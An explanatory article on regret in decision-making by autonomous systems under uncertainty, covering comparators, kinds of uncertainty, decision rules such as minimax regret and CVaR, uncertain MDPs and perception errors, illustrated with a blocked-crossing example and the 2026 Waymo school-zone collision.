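# High-regret actions by autonomous systems under uncertainty: causes and evaluation

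## What makes an action high-regret?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, and software agents that edit files or place orders. These systems act on partial information. A car's sensors can't detect what is behind a parked van, for example, and a purchasing program has no access to next month's prices. Some of the resulting actions turn out far worse than others the system could have taken. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, measures this shortfall as regret, which is the payoff of an alternative decision-maker's choice minus the payoff of the choice actually made. An action is high-regret when this difference is large.

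The alternative decision-maker in this definition is called the comparator, and the size of the regret depends heavily on what it knows. Almost any way of acting sometimes looks poor compared with a comparator that knows how everything turned out, but the same action may show no regret when the comparator knows only what the system knew. People who disagree about whether a machine acted badly are often using different comparators without saying so.

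Economists have studied regret as a feeling. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982) explores the idea that people feel a loss when they learn that another option would have served them better, and that some will give up money beforehand to avoid that feeling. This would explain choices that look irrational when judged only by money. The measure used for machines is a difference between payoffs, so anyone who has the payoffs can calculate it without considering feelings.

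### A crossing the vehicle cannot see into

In engineering terms, the state is how things are at a given moment, including anything the sensors haven't detected. An observation is the data from the sensors. A policy is the rule, often learned from data, that the system uses to choose an action based on its observations, and a payoff is a number for how good or bad the result is. When observations reveal only part of the state, engineers usually model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

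*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) sets up a decision model for a driver's aid. The state covers the order in which other vehicles arrived, whether a pedestrian is in the path of each, and the position, speed and heading of the driver's own car. The aid can recommend that the driver stop, yield or go. It maintains a belief, a probability for every possible state given all past actions and observations, and updates it by Bayes' rule with each new observation. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) applies the same framework to a pedestrian who may be standing behind an obstacle. The vehicle has to act without knowing whether the pedestrian exists or what they intend to do.

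A much smaller version is enough to show how regret works. A vehicle nears a crossing, and a van blocks its view. It can proceed or slow down, with these payoffs:

| | Crossing clear | Pedestrian there |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | −100 |
| Slow | −3 | −3 |

If the vehicle estimates a 2% chance of a pedestrian, proceeding has an expected value of 0.02 × −100 = −2 and slowing has an expected value of −3, so proceeding is better by 1. The two actions have equal expected value when the chance is 3%, and above that the vehicle should slow.

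These payoffs are meant to keep the arithmetic simple. They make hitting a person only about as bad as thirty-three needless slowdowns, so they should not be used in a real car.

### One action, several comparators

Suppose the vehicle proceeds and a pedestrian is there. It receives −100, whereas slowing would have given −3. Hindsight regret is the payoff of the best action, given what actually happened, minus the payoff received, so here it is −3 − (−100) = 97. If the crossing had been clear, proceeding would have had a hindsight regret of 0 and slowing one of 3.

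Suppose the belief was wrong and pedestrians are present on 10% of approaches. A comparator that knows this rate, but not whether a pedestrian is present this time, would slow down because the expected value is −10 for proceeding and −3 for slowing. The difference of 7 is the suboptimality gap, defined as the expected value of the best policy for the true environment minus that of the policy used. A third comparator, which shares the vehicle's mistaken 2% estimate, would also have proceeded, so the vehicle has no regret against it whatever the outcome.

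| What the comparator knows | Its choice | Regret of proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| That a pedestrian is there | Slow | 97 |
| That the crossing is clear | Proceed | 0 |
| The true chance, 10% | Slow | 7 (expected) |
| Only the system's own belief, 2% | Proceed | 0 |

The gap of 7 is the price of acting on wrong beliefs, and Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the general formula for it:

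$$d(p_n, p_{\text{eval}}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{eval}}(z)}\left[\ell(a_n^*, z) - \ell(a_{\text{eval}}^*, z)\right]$$

Here z is the unknown fact (pedestrian or no pedestrian) and ℓ is the loss, a payoff with its sign reversed. The system's beliefs are p_n, and p_eval is a reference distribution that stands in for the truth. The starred actions are the best ones under each. For the crossing, the formula gives 10 − 3 = 7. Bickford Smith and colleagues also stress that an action that is optimal under a system's beliefs may still be a poor one, since being optimal in this sense does not show that the beliefs match reality. The vehicle at the crossing expects to lose 2 per approach but loses 10, and it could not detect this error from its own calculation.

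A system without hindsight can still use hindsight regret to guide its choices, because averaged over the possible outcomes, it ranks actions exactly as expected value does. At a 2% chance of a pedestrian, the expected hindsight regret of proceeding is 0.02 × 97 = 1.94, and that of slowing is 0.98 × 3 = 2.94. Proceeding is better by 1, the same margin as under expected value. The rankings match because expected hindsight regret is the expected payoff of a perfectly informed chooser (here −0.06) minus the expected payoff of the action, and the first figure is the same for every action. This holds as long as the vehicle's choice does not affect whether a pedestrian is there. Some other rules can rank actions differently from expected value. Minimax regret, for example, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is slowing.

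On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car encountered a blocked view near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about forty feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone. A nine-year-old got out of the last car in a queue of five and quickly crossed the road between two of the stopped vehicles. The Waymo car braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries.

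Whether this was a high-regret action depends on which driver the car is compared with. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car was traveling at under 6 mph at contact, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the company's model. The car's regret relative to that driver is negative. (Regret can't be negative relative to a comparator that always finds the best action, but it can be relative to a modeled human driver.) Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent human would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off before a panic stop became necessary, or would have taken another route. If the car is compared with that driver, its regret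 is positive.

Both claims can be true. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of Waymo's system in reconstructed fatal collisions, separates a road user's ability to stay out of a conflict from the response once the conflict exists. Waymo's 14 mph figure concerns the response, while Koopman's objection and the federal road-safety regulator's investigation concern everything before it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened that investigation, which examines whether the car used appropriate caution given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the children present. All of that was in principle knowable before the child appeared. When the NTSB published its account in March 2026, it was still determining the probable cause.

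Even a comparator that only responds to conflicts has settings that someone must choose. Waymo's established human model is NIEON, a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes NIEON as reacting after a delay that depends on surprise, then braking increasingly hard up to a maximum. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make the test stricter by choosing a faster response time, much like picking a different percentile of the human population. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced another model, ReD (Reference Driver), which can also represent a driver who anticipates trouble and avoids entering the conflict. A comparator of that type could at least address Koopman's point, though its results would still depend on how much foresight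 its designers gave it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The vehicle at the crossing faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and more data about the probabilities would not remove it. Even if pedestrians were known to be there on exactly 10% of approaches, that figure would not show whether this is one of them. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce, such as not knowing whether the figure is 2% or 10%. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with a guess at whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

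When the true chance is 10%, the vehicle's expected hindsight regret from proceeding is 0.10 × 97 = 9.7. Of this, 7 is the suboptimality gap, which better knowledge of the probability would remove. The other 2.7 is the expected hindsight regret of slowing (0.90 × 3), which remains even under the best available policy.

The line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is less firm than the arithmetic suggests. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on engineering risk, treats uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if not. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, adds that even aleatory uncertainty can be reduced by reformulating the problem, for instance by measuring something extra. Here, the extra measurement could come from a camera on the far side of the van.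 The pedestrian is either there or not, and the 10% reflects only what can be seen from the car. With the camera's picture, the vehicle would slow only when it had to, and its expected payoff would rise from −3 to −0.3. This gain of 2.7 is exactly the part that had looked irreducible.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for so many different quantities that the distinction is no longer useful to them. They propose starting instead from the decision and its losses. How much uncertainty is reducible then depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy that governs which data the system collects. The policy matters because a car that always avoids a certain street will never find out how often children cross there.

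The kind of uncertainty does not affect which choice is best in a single forced decision. *Decision making with epistemic uncertainty under safety constraints* (2009), a study of earthquake-resistant design, found that optimal Bayesian decisions depend only on the total uncertainty and on how that total varies over a project's life. For example, a vehicle might assign a 90% probability to a crossing being quiet, with a 1% chance of a pedestrian, and a 10% probability to it being busy, with an 11% chance. The average chance of a pedestrian is 2%, so the vehicle should proceed, just as it should if it were certain that the chance was 2%.

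The answer changes if the system can learn more before committing itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend the distinction on the ground that a decision-maker can often refuse or delay a decision, or act to reduce its uncertainty. If the unsure vehicle had a map showing which type of crossing this is, it would slow at the busy ones and save 8 each time (−3 instead of −11). Since one crossing in ten is busy, the map is worth 0.8 per approach to this vehicle, but nothing to the vehicle that is rightly certain of 2%.

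### Bad luck and bad decisions

A single outcome does not prove whether a decision was good or bad. A vehicle that correctly estimates a 2% chance of a pedestrian and proceeds will still meet one about one time in fifty, with a hindsight regret of 97. Given these payoffs and what the vehicle can see of the crossing, no policy would have done better on average. A vehicle that estimates 2% when the true probability is 10% makes a worse decision every time, yet nine times out of ten it meets no pedestrian.

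More trials help, though twenty are still too few to be sure. Over twenty independent approaches, the vehicle with the correct belief has a 33% chance of at least one collision, and the one with the mistaken belief has a 12% chance of none. An assessor who judged vehicles only by whether they had collided would be wrong about the first vehicle roughly one time in three and the second roughly one time in eight.

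People judge decisions partly by their outcomes. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which students read about medical decisions or monetary gambles that someone else had made under uncertainty, and how they turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. The first study had only 20 participants, too few to rely on alone, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 under a preregistered plan and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

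Outcomes do carry some information about whether the beliefs behind a decision were right. Suppose an investigator initially considers 2% and 10% equally likely to be the true chance that a pedestrian is behind the van. Finding a pedestrian there once raises the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to 83%, because this is five times as likely if that figure is right. One clear crossing lowers it only to 48%. A collision is therefore a good reason to recheck the beliefs behind the decision, but an uneventful trip is hardly any reason to trust them.

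Sometimes nobody learns what the alternative action would have led to. Giacomo Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* addresses this case. A decision-maker who sees only the outcome can narrow the state down to those that would have produced it, but may not be able to narrow it further. For example, slowing pays −3 whether or not a pedestrian is present. If the vehicle logs only the payoff, nobody can tell from the log whether the hindsight regret of slowing was 0 (a pedestrian was present) or 3 (the road was clear). If the vehicle had proceeded, the logged payoff would be enough to determine the regret, because proceeding pays differently in the two states.

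### What counts as high

Whether an action counts as high-regret depends on the payoff scale, the threshold and the list of available alternatives. If the payoff for hitting a pedestrian is −1,000 instead of −100, the break-even chance of a collision drops from 3% to 0.3%. A vehicle that proceeds at 2% is then making a poor choice by its own payoffs, with an expected value of −20 compared with −3 for not proceeding. A scale is harder to establish for systems with no explicit payoffs, which is one reason a metric for searching driving records uses probabilities instead.

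A regret threshold is meaningful only with a stated comparator. With a threshold of 50 on hindsight regret, the vehicle with the correct 2% belief commits a high-regret action once in fifty approaches, through bad luck alone. A threshold of 5 on the suboptimality gap would never flag that vehicle but would flag the mistaken one at every approach, including uneventful ones. The gap is therefore the better guide to whether a policy needs fixing, but it is much harder to measure because it requires the true probability, which no sensor provides.

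Regret also depends on which alternatives are counted, even when the vehicle's action stays the same. Suppose the example also included a short detour along a parallel street, which pays −1 with or without a pedestrian at the crossing. Even with the vehicle's own 2% belief that a pedestrian is there, proceeding would then have an expected payoff 1 lower than the detour's. If a pedestrian is there, the hindsight regret of proceeding would rise from 97 to 99. But the detour counts as an alternative only if the decision is dated to before the vehicle passes the turning. In Santa Monica, once the child was in the road, the only options left were emergency braking or steering. An evaluation that starts at that point leaves out the options Koopman had in mind.

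Doing nothing can also be a high-regret action, and Stop is one of the three actions in the intersection model. A vehicle that slows at every blocked view gives up 2.9 each time the chance of a pedestrian is only 0.1% (−3 against −0.1). Each of these slowdowns is well below a threshold of 5, but a thousand of them add up to 2,900. A single failure to move can also do harm if a vehicle halts in a live lane with a lorry close behind. After the Santa Monica collision, the car came to rest in its travel lane. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Whether a car should stay put after a collision depends on whether someone may be lying in front of its wheels and whether it is about to cause a second crash. NHTSA is investigating both the car's approach and its response after the impact.

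## Should a system minimise regret, expected loss or the worst loss?

A car that can stop, yield or go needs a rule for comparing those options when it doesn't know what payoff each will bring. It could maximise expected utility, maximise its worst payoff (maximin), minimise its largest regret (minimax regret), or maximise its average payoff over the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). No rule is best for every problem, and the choice depends mostly on whether anyone can justify the probabilities and how much a rare disaster should count.

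### Four rules for a single decision

Let u(a, s) be the payoff of action a in condition s, and p(s) the probability of s. Maximising expected payoff is the same as minimising expected loss.

Expected utility weights each payoff by its probability:

$$\max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The main argument for minimising expected loss is consistency. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms for rational choice and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if maximising expected utility under some probabilities of their own. Charles Manski explains a practical advantage in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Decision-makers who maximise expected utility take the same actions whether they plan in advance how to respond to any data that might arrive, or wait for the data, update by Bayes' rule and then choose.

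Maximin looks only at the worst payoff of each action:

$$\max_a \min_s u(a,s)$$

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, defended this rule in 1950 as generally reasonable when the probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. If the list of conditions is complete, the rule also guarantees that the payoff won't fall below the figure it maximised.

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed, compares each action with the best one for each condition:

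$$\min_a \max_s \left[\max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s)\right]$$

Like maximin, minimax regret needs no probabilities. It appeals to Manski because it keeps the decision-maker uniformly close to the best choice and gives balanced consideration to all conditions. If every action does equally badly in some condition, that condition adds no regret and doesn't influence the choice, whereas under maximin it could be the only condition that counts.

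CVaR averages the payoff over the worst share β of outcomes:

$$\max_a \max_t \left\{ t - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; t - u(a,s))\big] \right\}$$

The inner maximum, over t, equals that average. When β is 1, the rule matches expected utility, and as β shrinks towards 0 it approaches maximin, so an operator can set the degree of caution by choosing β. At the blocked crossing with a 2% chance of a pedestrian, the worst 5% of outcomes average −40 if the car proceeds and −3 if it slows, so it would slow even though proceeding has the higher expected payoff. But CVaR needs good probabilities for rare outcomes, where data are scarcest, since the worst 1% of 1,000 recorded trips is only ten trips.

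The rules can select different actions even in a tiny problem. Suppose three actions have these payoffs in two conditions: A = (8, 0), B = (2, 4) and C = (0, 10). In the table, the conditions are assumed to be equally likely, and CVaR is the average over the worst half of outcomes.

| Rule | Choice from A and B | Choice from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A (4 against 3) | C (5) |
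| Maximin | B (2 against 0) | B (2) |
| Minimax regret | A (largest regret 4, against 6) | B (largest regret 6) |
| CVaR, worst half | B (2 against 0) | B (2) |

### How an unchosen option changes the choice

An odd feature of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between two others, even when the new option is not chosen. Suppose A has payoffs of 8 and 0 in two conditions, and B has payoffs of 2 and 4. A falls short of the best available payoff by 0 and 4, and B by 6 and 0, so the rule selects A, which has the smaller maximum shortfall. Adding C, with payoffs of 0 and 10, raises the best payoff in the second condition from 4 to 10. A now falls short by 0 and 10, B by 6 and 6, and C by 8 and 0, so the rule selects B.

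Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. The rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option may lead someone to choose it but should not reverse their choice between two others.

A defender of minimax regret can answer that C is relevant. With C available, A falls short of the best result in the second condition by 10 instead of 4, which matters to anyone who wants to stay close to the best achievable result. This reply is convincing when the options are set by circumstances, like the roads open to a car. It is weaker when engineers drew up the list, because they could then reverse a machine's choice by adding an option it would never take.

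B is also a strange choice because it never has the highest expected payoff of the three, whatever the probabilities of the two conditions. Tossing a fair coin between A and C gives average payoffs of 4 and 5, which beat B's 2 and 4. If the system may randomise, the minimax-regret choice is instead to take A with probability 4/9 and C with probability 5/9, which lowers the largest expected regret from 6 to about 4.4.

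A randomising system's choice still depends on which options are available. When only A and B are available, it takes A 60% of the time. If it then gains a reckless option, D = (−100, 10), it never takes D but now takes B every time.

The other rules also have failings. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such criteria axiomatically, treating the uncertain world as the other player in a game. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties that a rational criterion should have and noted that no commonly used criterion has all eight. His iterated form of minimax regret has them only in problems that meet certain conditions, and he gave examples showing that those conditions can't be dropped.

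### Too much caution, or probabilities nobody can justify

Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951 and pointed out that it can make a decision-maker behave as if completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence there is. Manski's slides give an example. A planner knows the success rate of an existing treatment but not that of a new one, and runs a trial of the new treatment. A planner who follows maximin and thinks the new treatment could be worse will keep the old one whatever the trial shows, even if the new treatment succeeds a hundred times out of a hundred. This is because maximin ranks plans by their worst case, and any plan that sometimes adopts the new treatment does worse than the old one if the new treatment is inferior.

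Minimax regret is much closer to common sense. When every success rate is possible, the planner roughly adopts the new treatment if its success rate in the trial beat the old treatment's known rate. Suppose the known rate is 50%, the trial has only ten subjects, and the planner tosses a coin if exactly five succeed. The expected success rate under this plan is never more than about 3 percentage points below that of the better treatment. Under maximin, the shortfall can reach 50 points. An operator deciding whether to replace a robot's proven policy with a new one faces the same problem.

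But decisions made by minimax regret can also fail to reflect the evidence. Manski cites a 2009 result by Jörg Stoye for trials in which patients differ on a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure. If the planner assumes nothing about how the responses of similar patients are related, the minimax-regret choice does not depend on the data, because the trial contains nobody exactly like the next patient. A robot that never encounters the same scene twice would be in the same position unless its designers assumed that similar scenes have similar consequences.

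Expected utility does use the evidence, but its answer depends on the planner's initial probabilities. Suppose six of ten trial subjects recover and the known rate is again 50%. A planner who initially treated every success rate as equally likely now estimates 58% and adopts the new treatment. A sceptic whose initial beliefs were equivalent to having seen two successes and eight failures estimates 40% and rejects it. With 600 recoveries among 1,000 subjects, both would estimate about 60% and adopt it. Enough data will settle this kind of disagreement, but for a rare or unprecedented hazard there may never be enough.

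Savage's axioms don't help here, because they require probabilities to be consistent but not accurate. Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg questioned the axioms themselves. In Ellsberg's best-known example, many people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of colours than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities can explain that preference.

Manski concludes that there is no optimal way to choose among undominated options, only reasonable ways. For a machine, expected utility seems the natural default when engineers can estimate probabilities from long records, and CVaR is a sensible modification if the operator wants extra protection against the worst outcomes. Minimax regret makes more sense when engineers can list the plausible ways the world might work but can't say how likely each one is. Maximin is hard to justify unless a guaranteed minimum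 matters more than anything else the system could achieve.

### Many decisions in a row

Most systems make a sequence of decisions, and each one affects the situation in which the next arises. Engineers often model this as a Markov decision process (MDP). It resembles the POMDP of the previous section, except that the system can see the current state. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of moving to each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward for each move, a starting distribution over states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π in the model M is its expected discounted total reward:

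$$V(M,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t), s_{t+1})\right]$$

V*(M) is the value of the best policy for that model.

An uncertain MDP is a set of candidate models, any of which might be the true one. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) includes an example about machine maintenance. The machine's condition runs from 0 (healthy) to 5 (failed), and at each step the operator can wait or can service, repair or replace the machine. If the operator waits, there is a 35% chance that the machine gets one level worse, and servicing cuts this to 12%. A repair restores full health 75% of the time, and a replacement always does. The operator doesn't know in advance which of three repair costs and six replacement costs will apply, so there are eighteen models. A policy that replaces the machine readily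 is good when replacements cost 1 but poor when they cost 6.

The worst-case regret of a policy is its largest shortfall across the models:

$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \left[V^*(M) - V(M,\pi)\right]$$

For any one model, the bracketed term is the suboptimality gap. The formula averages over chance events within each model (aleatoric uncertainty) and takes the worst case across models (epistemic uncertainty). A minimax-regret policy minimises this worst case.

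Finding such a policy is much harder than solving a single MDP. In one MDP, the best action in a state depends only on what can follow it, so a program can choose it using the values of the next states. With several models, a policy that looks only at the current state has to take the same action there whichever model is true. Whether that action is acceptable depends on how much regret the policy builds up in other states under each model, so the program can no longer choose actions one state at a time. Checking every policy is also infeasible, because a maintenance problem with 51 condition levels and four actions has about 5 × 10³⁰ policies.

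Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into an uncertain MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause has three parts and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. In the MDP, each variable is a state with two actions, "true" and "false". Each clause becomes a separate model, which gives a reward of 1 if the policy's choices satisfy that clause. Any single clause can be satisfied on its own, so V* is 1 in every model. A policy with zero worst-case regret must therefore satisfy all the clauses at once, and finding one solves the puzzle.

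### Sampling models, and preparing a few policies

Earlier methods for minimax regret could handle uncertainty about rewards but not about how actions change the state. In 2013, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues handled both in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. They sampled a limited number of the possible models and used a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) to search for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the sample. They selected models whose optimal policies differed as much as possible, rather than keeping a random sample. On a four-by-four grid with a horizon of five steps, fifteen models chosen this way were enough to bring the regret on the sample within 10% of the regret on 250 test models.

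Ahmed and colleagues also introduced a measure that is easier to compute, cumulative expected regret, which compares each reward with the best immediate reward available in the same state. This regret adds up step by step, so when the uncertainties in different states are independent, a program can minimise it by working backwards from the final step. On a stock-control problem the method earned much more than maximin, although the advantage shrank as costs rose relative to revenue. Its weakness is that it treats giving up reward now for a larger one later as a mistake. When they compared the true regret of policies built on the two measures, they found no correlation as the number of samples grew, and they could not explain why.

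Lutz and colleagues relax the problem in another way. They assume that someone will identify the true model shortly before the system starts, but that there is only time or money to prepare and approve a few policies in advance. A rescue team, for example, may train for several possible layouts of a disaster area and then survey the site before going in. The task is to prepare k policies so that, whichever model turns out to be true, at least one has low regret:

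$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\; \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; \min_{i}\; \left[V^*(M) - V(M,\pi_i)\right]$$

The KAPS algorithm runs one search inside another. The outer search divides the models into k groups, and the inner search looks for the best shared policy for each group. Both use branch and bound, a method that splits the possible solutions into batches and calculates a level of regret that no solution in a batch can go below. If the best solution found so far has regret at or below that level, the algorithm discards the batch. For a batch of policies, KAPS calculates the level as if each model could use the policy in the batch that is best for it, since no shared policy can do better than that. Given enough time, KAPS is guaranteed to find the best solution.

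With a single policy (k = 1) and a limit of five minutes, KAPS found the lowest regret of any method on 11 of 13 test problems. On the other two, the exact version of the 2013 program was better by 0.01. KAPS also proved its answer optimal on nine problems, against three for the older program. Its advantage in regret was sometimes large. In a taxi-routing problem, KAPS reached a regret of 12.5 and the next best method 21.3. But on five of the 13 problems, simply solving each model separately and keeping whichever of those policies had the lowest worst-case regret did just as well in about a second.

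Adding a second policy reduced worst-case regret more than adding any later one. One test was a version of Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without knowing where the holes are and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. On the smallest grid, the best single policy had a worst-case regret of 1.00, and using two policies reduced it to zero. A second policy also reduced regret to zero in a power-management problem and substantially in the other problems. On the maintenance problem with k = 2, KAPS proved its answers optimal within about 100 seconds for up to 501 states or 100 models.

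These are small problems, and the large gains from a second policy depend on knowing the true model before starting. A delivery robot can check the weather before it leaves, but not whether a door at the far end of a corridor is locked. Lutz and colleagues also exclude policies with memory, because such a policy could infer the true model while running and so act as several policies in one.

### Finding out along the way

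Zhao, Cui and colleagues, in *Regret-Optimal Supervisory Control of Partially-Known Discrete-Event Systems*, study a system that knows every state that could exist but, in some states, can learn which moves are possible only by arriving there. Regret is the cost incurred minus the lowest cost the system could have achieved if it had known the true layout from the start. The aim is to minimise the largest regret across all possible layouts.

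Zhao and colleagues argue that minimising worst-case cost instead of regret would make the system too cautious, because that rule doesn't account for the benefit of what exploring might reveal. Suppose a robot has a reliable route that costs 10 and an unexplored shortcut. If the shortcut is open, the trip costs 4. If it is blocked, the robot must turn back and the whole trip costs 12. The worst-case cost is 10 for the reliable route and 12 for trying the shortcut, so a robot that minimises worst-case cost takes the reliable route. The largest regret is 6 for the reliable route (10 − 4, if the shortcut was open) but only 2 for trying the shortcut (12 − 10, if it was blocked), so a robot using minimax regret tries the shortcut.

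Their method treats the task as a game in which one player steers the system, another controls the events that the system can't prevent, and a third decides what the unknown states contain. The third player has to commit at the start, so a door that was locked on the first visit will still be locked on the second. The paper gives an algorithm and a theorem that the algorithm minimises regret, but reports no experiments.

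### Regret-optimal control and its baseline

Control engineers design controllers that keep a physical quantity, such as an aircraft's height, near its target despite disturbances like gusts of wind. Regret-optimal control compares the controller's cost with that of a baseline controller that has more information. The baseline often knows every disturbance in advance, including future ones, so this is a form of hindsight regret. Liu and Seiler (2025), in *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline*, ask what else the baseline should know when the engineers are unsure how the machine itself behaves. In their version it also knows the machine's true behaviour. The design goal is

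$$J(K,d,\Delta) - J(K^{nc}_{d,\Delta},d,\Delta) < \gamma_R^2\,\lVert d\rVert^2$$

for every disturbance d and every possible deviation Δ from the engineers' best guess about the machine. J is the cost, K is the controller, K^nc is the all-knowing baseline, and ‖d‖² is the total squared size of the disturbances. A smaller γ_R means a tighter limit on regret.

The test of this idea uses a system with one state. At each step the state is multiplied by a number. The engineers' best guess for that number is 0.5, but it could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 1.4. If it is above 1, the state grows without limit unless the controller acts. A controller designed only for the best guess achieves a γ_R of 0.94 if that guess is right, but its regret rises sharply as the true number moves away from 0.5. A second controller, designed for the whole range, achieves 3.15 against a baseline fixed at the best guess.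 A third, designed against a baseline that uses the true number, achieves 3.75.

The figures for the second and third controllers use different baselines, so the third's worse figure does not mean it performs worse. When Liu and Seiler measured both against the baseline that is given the true number, the third had consistently lower regret, especially when the true number was far from the best guess. A fixed baseline can understate how much performance is lost to uncertainty, because it shows what was achievable on the machine the engineers expected, not the one they have. However, 3.75 is not a strict guarantee. The third controller's regret slightly exceeds it near the top of the range, because the design method uses a straight-line approximation to a more complicated relationship.

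## How do wrong beliefs about the surroundings become high-regret actions?

Every decision rule starts from a description of the situation, so a car can apply its rule perfectly and still do badly if the description is wrong. Driving software usually works in stages. Sensors take measurements, and a perception program turns them into a belief about which objects are nearby. A prediction program then estimates where each object will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller works the brakes and steering.

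An error can enter at any of these stages. At the crossing, the parked van may hide the pedestrian from the camera. The perception program may label a glimpse of a coat as a plastic sheet, or the prediction program may predict that a person will wait at the kerb when they are about to step out. The planner may prepare only for an empty road, and the brakes may respond late. These errors can all lead to the same collision, but they need different repairs.

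Wrong beliefs cause regret only when they change the action. At the crossing, slowing is the better choice when the chance of a pedestrian is above 3%. A vehicle that estimates 0.1% when the true chance is 2% loses nothing, even though its estimate is too low by a factor of twenty, because proceeding is still the right choice. If it estimates 2% when the true chance is 4%, the error is only a factor of two, but the vehicle proceeds when it should slow and loses 1 per approach on average.

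### Beliefs built from partial evidence

The crossing is only partially observable, so situations that call for different actions can look identical. The road beside a van looks the same whether or not someone is standing behind the van, so a policy that reacts only to the current picture must act the same way in both cases. A policy with memory can tell the two cases apart if, for instance, the car detected a child walking behind the van five seconds earlier.

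The car's belief, also called its belief state, condenses that memory into probabilities. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of state s′:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

T is the chance that the world moves from s to s′, and O is the chance of the observation if s′ is the true state. The sum uses T and the old belief to predict the new state, O reweights that prediction by the new evidence, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If T and O are accurate, the belief state keeps everything in the history that matters for later decisions, so the planner can ignore the raw recordings.

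Suppose a sensor that looks for feet under the van fires 70% of the time when someone is there and 50% of the time when nobody is. If the vehicle initially puts the probability of a pedestrian at 2%, one firing raises it to 2.8%, and the vehicle still proceeds. A second raises it to 3.8%, and the vehicle slows. Ten in a row would raise it to 37%. But a vehicle that resets the probability to 2% before each reading never gets past 2.8%, so it proceeds however often the sensor fires. Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

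Counting the same evidence repeatedly is just as harmful. If the sensor detects nothing ten times and the software treats the readings as independent, the calculated probability falls to about 0.01%. But if a raised kerb hides the feet in every reading, the ten readings provide no more evidence than one, and the correct probability is 1.2%.

### The value of looking first

So far, the vehicle at the crossing has had to proceed or slow without a clear view past the van. Suppose it can also creep forward until its camera has that view, and then choose. The delay counts as a loss of 0.5.

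| | Crossing clear | Pedestrian there | Expected value at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | −100 | −2 |
| Slow | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Creep forward, then choose | −0.5 | −3.5 | −0.56 |

Creeping raises the expected value from −2 to −0.56. This gain of 1.44 is the 1.94 value of a perfect view minus the 0.5 penalty for obtaining it. The value of the view equals the expected hindsight regret of proceeding blind, because a perfect view removes all of that regret. With a camera that misses one pedestrian in ten, the expected value of creeping is about −0.75, still much better than proceeding blind.

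A planner can find the option of creeping forward only if it accounts for what it will know later. If it looks for a single fixed course of action, it would account for the drawbacks of creeping but find no benefit, since the benefit comes entirely from being able to act differently depending on what comes into view.

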